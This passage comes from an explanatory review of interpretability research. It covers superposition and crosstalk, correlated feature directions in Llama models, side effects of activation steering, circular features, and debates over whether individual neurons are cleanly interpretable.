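Random vectors reach a ratio close to 1 without any training. So do ten copies of an orthonormal basis, even though no decoder can distinguish the features that share a vector. A ratio close to 1 therefore does not by itself show that training has found an efficient arrangement, although researchers have interpreted similar ratios this way.

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks. In those trained on squared error, the ratio R ranged from 18.6 to 32.3 because some features had much shorter vectors than others. In those trained on the fourth power of the error, R was within 0.1 percent of 1. Untrained random vectors of the same sizes also gave an R within 2 percent of 1, so R alone hardly distinguishes a successful network from an untrained one.

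The networks trained on the fourth power still did better than random vectors. With 50 neurons, linear classification could first fail at about 4.5 active features, compared with 3.2 for random vectors. With 400 neurons, the figures were 10.5 and 8.9. The advantage shrank from 42 to 18 percent as the networks grew. Borobia and colleagues could not tell whether the decline reflects a real limit or resulted from training every network for the same number of steps.

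Minimising crosstalk does not always minimise task error. In one experiment, researchers kept random representation vectors fixed and trained only the probes. The trained probes had nearly twice the minimum crosstalk, but their task error was less than a quarter of that of the minimum-crosstalk probes. When the representation vectors were trained too, the network achieved both low crosstalk and low error.

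### Related features point in similar directions

Giving similar directions to two features that tend to occur together can reduce errors. Suppose a single dimension stores two features, each with mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If both have the representation vector 1, the state is their sum, and the best linear estimate of each feature is half the state. The error is half the difference between the features, so its variance is (1 − 0.8)/2, or 10 percent of each feature's variance. With the vectors 1 and −1, the error variance is 90 percent of each feature's variance.

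For independent features, both arrangements lose half the variance under a linear decoder, but with a ReLU, opposite vectors work better if the features are rare. The best arrangement therefore depends on which features occur together. A language model's features are likely to be spread less evenly than those of the toy networks for this reason.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found such a structure in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They constructed directions for 32 contrasts, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For each contrast they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted the model's average state for one word from its average state for the other, and averaged the ten differences. They compared the results with a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on the same 32 scales.

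A word's position along a direction predicted people's survey ratings, with correlations from about 0.3 to more than 0.8 depending on the scale. When people's ratings on two scales were strongly correlated, the corresponding directions in the model also tended to have a large cosine between them.

If the 32 directions were perpendicular, any three would account for 9 percent of their total variance. The three main components accounted for more than 45 percent in the small model and more than 33 percent in the large one. These models have 3,072 and 8,192 dimensions, far more than 32 perpendicular directions require, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the overlap. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because words such as "beautiful" and "good" share a positive tone, but that tone is itself a property the model represents.

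### Side effects of changing one direction

Researchers often steer a model by adding a feature's vector to its internal state. Adding a vector of length L changes the reading of any unit-length probe by L times the cosine between the vector and the probe. If L is one third of the state's length, the reading along a random direction in 3,072 dimensions shifts by about 0.6 percent of the state's length. For a probe with a cosine of 0.3, the shift is 10 percent.

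Kozlowski and Boutyline made changes of this size. They added each direction to the model's state at the positions of a target word, then asked which of two opposites the model associated with that word. Steering "piano" towards beautiful, for example, can also make the model more likely to call it soft. Across pairs of contrasts, this side effect was larger when the two directions had a larger cosine.

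Steering had much weaker side effects in the 70-billion-parameter model, but its intended effects were weaker too, so the model was more resistant to steering in general. Tests on two sizes of Qwen3 gave similar results.

Such side effects are not necessarily errors. If beautiful things tend to be soft, evidence that something is beautiful should also raise a model's estimate of its softness. The side effect is unwanted when an engineer means to change only one property. The engineer can then subtract from the steering vector the part that affects the probes to be protected, but this also removes some of the intended change when the directions overlap strongly.

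### Features that need more than one direction

Some properties need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months likewise. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle have a cosine of 0.62 between neighbours, which would be a severe overlap for seven independent features. But a text usually refers to one day at a time, so with unit vectors and a threshold of 0.81, seven linear classifiers in a single plane can tell the days apart with a margin of 0.19. The thousand classifiers around a circle are arranged the same way, but their margin is much smaller.

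Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire gives two examples from vision models in *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast. In one, a "rabbit" feature spans a few dimensions, with the ears in one part of the subspace and the face in another. In the other, a model processes a video of a walking wolf, and its state moves through a subspace of a few dimensions in sync with the animal's movement.

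When features span more than one dimension, near-orthogonality has to apply to whole subspaces. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a projection of length √(r/d) onto an r-dimensional subspace, so a two-dimensional feature picks up √2 times as much crosstalk as a single direction. The increase is small when r is small. Measurement is a larger problem because a sparse autoencoder may cover one circular feature with many latents, making closely related points on the circle look like separate, heavily overlapping features.

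### Individual neurons as features

The theory of superposition arose partly to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. But a network can have such neurons without having more features than dimensions. For example, the feature directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are perpendicular, yet if each coordinate is a neuron, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition from Prieto and colleagues (2026), under which superposition depends on whether the feature directions overlap, not on how individual neurons respond.

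In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenges the evidence from a classic example in the image model InceptionV1, where a feature for cars seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons and recovered by later neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, says that no later neuron reads that combination. The paper attributes the model's most confusing neurons to flaws in its architecture. In a version of the same size, trained on the same data but with changes that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

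A neuron has two poles, its positive activations and its negative activations. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. Many odd combinations reflect how the neuron changed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

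Other studies support parts of this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron may still serve unrelated purposes at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

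Cammarata's essay had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work.

### How many neurons matter at once

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs for each token. The model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups per token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted whether they would fire on a passage with 95 percent accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. They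 also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from 14,000 to 286,000.

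These counts matter for interference because they suggest how large k might be. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and a 5,376-dimensional state, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. If each added a separate feature of equal strength along a random direction, the typical crosstalk from one layer would be √(4,600/5,376), or about 0.9, nearly as large as the signal. Later layers therefore cannot be reading all these contributions separately with simple linear probes. A few contributions may be much stronger than the rest, or many neurons may add to the same feature. Shone and Dunlap's findings fit the second possibility. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

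### Clean neurons in a crowded state

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains that each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the model's running state, called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. The neurons' output vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular, even if every neuron has a single clear meaning.

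In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a model working near full capacity to store extra features in almost perpendicular directions (superposition) in the residual stream, but not among its neurons. Compression is needed more in the stream, and using superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Correcting that noise would probably use more capacity than superposition saved.

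The matrices from LFM2.5-350M include the output vectors that neurons add to the shared state, and the neurons outnumber its dimensions 4.5 to 1. The unavoidable crosstalk between these vectors was again higher than for random vectors, though by only about 1 percent in some layers. The evidence for interpretable neurons therefore weakens the case for superposition inside the neuron layers, but the neurons' output vectors must still overlap in the shared state.
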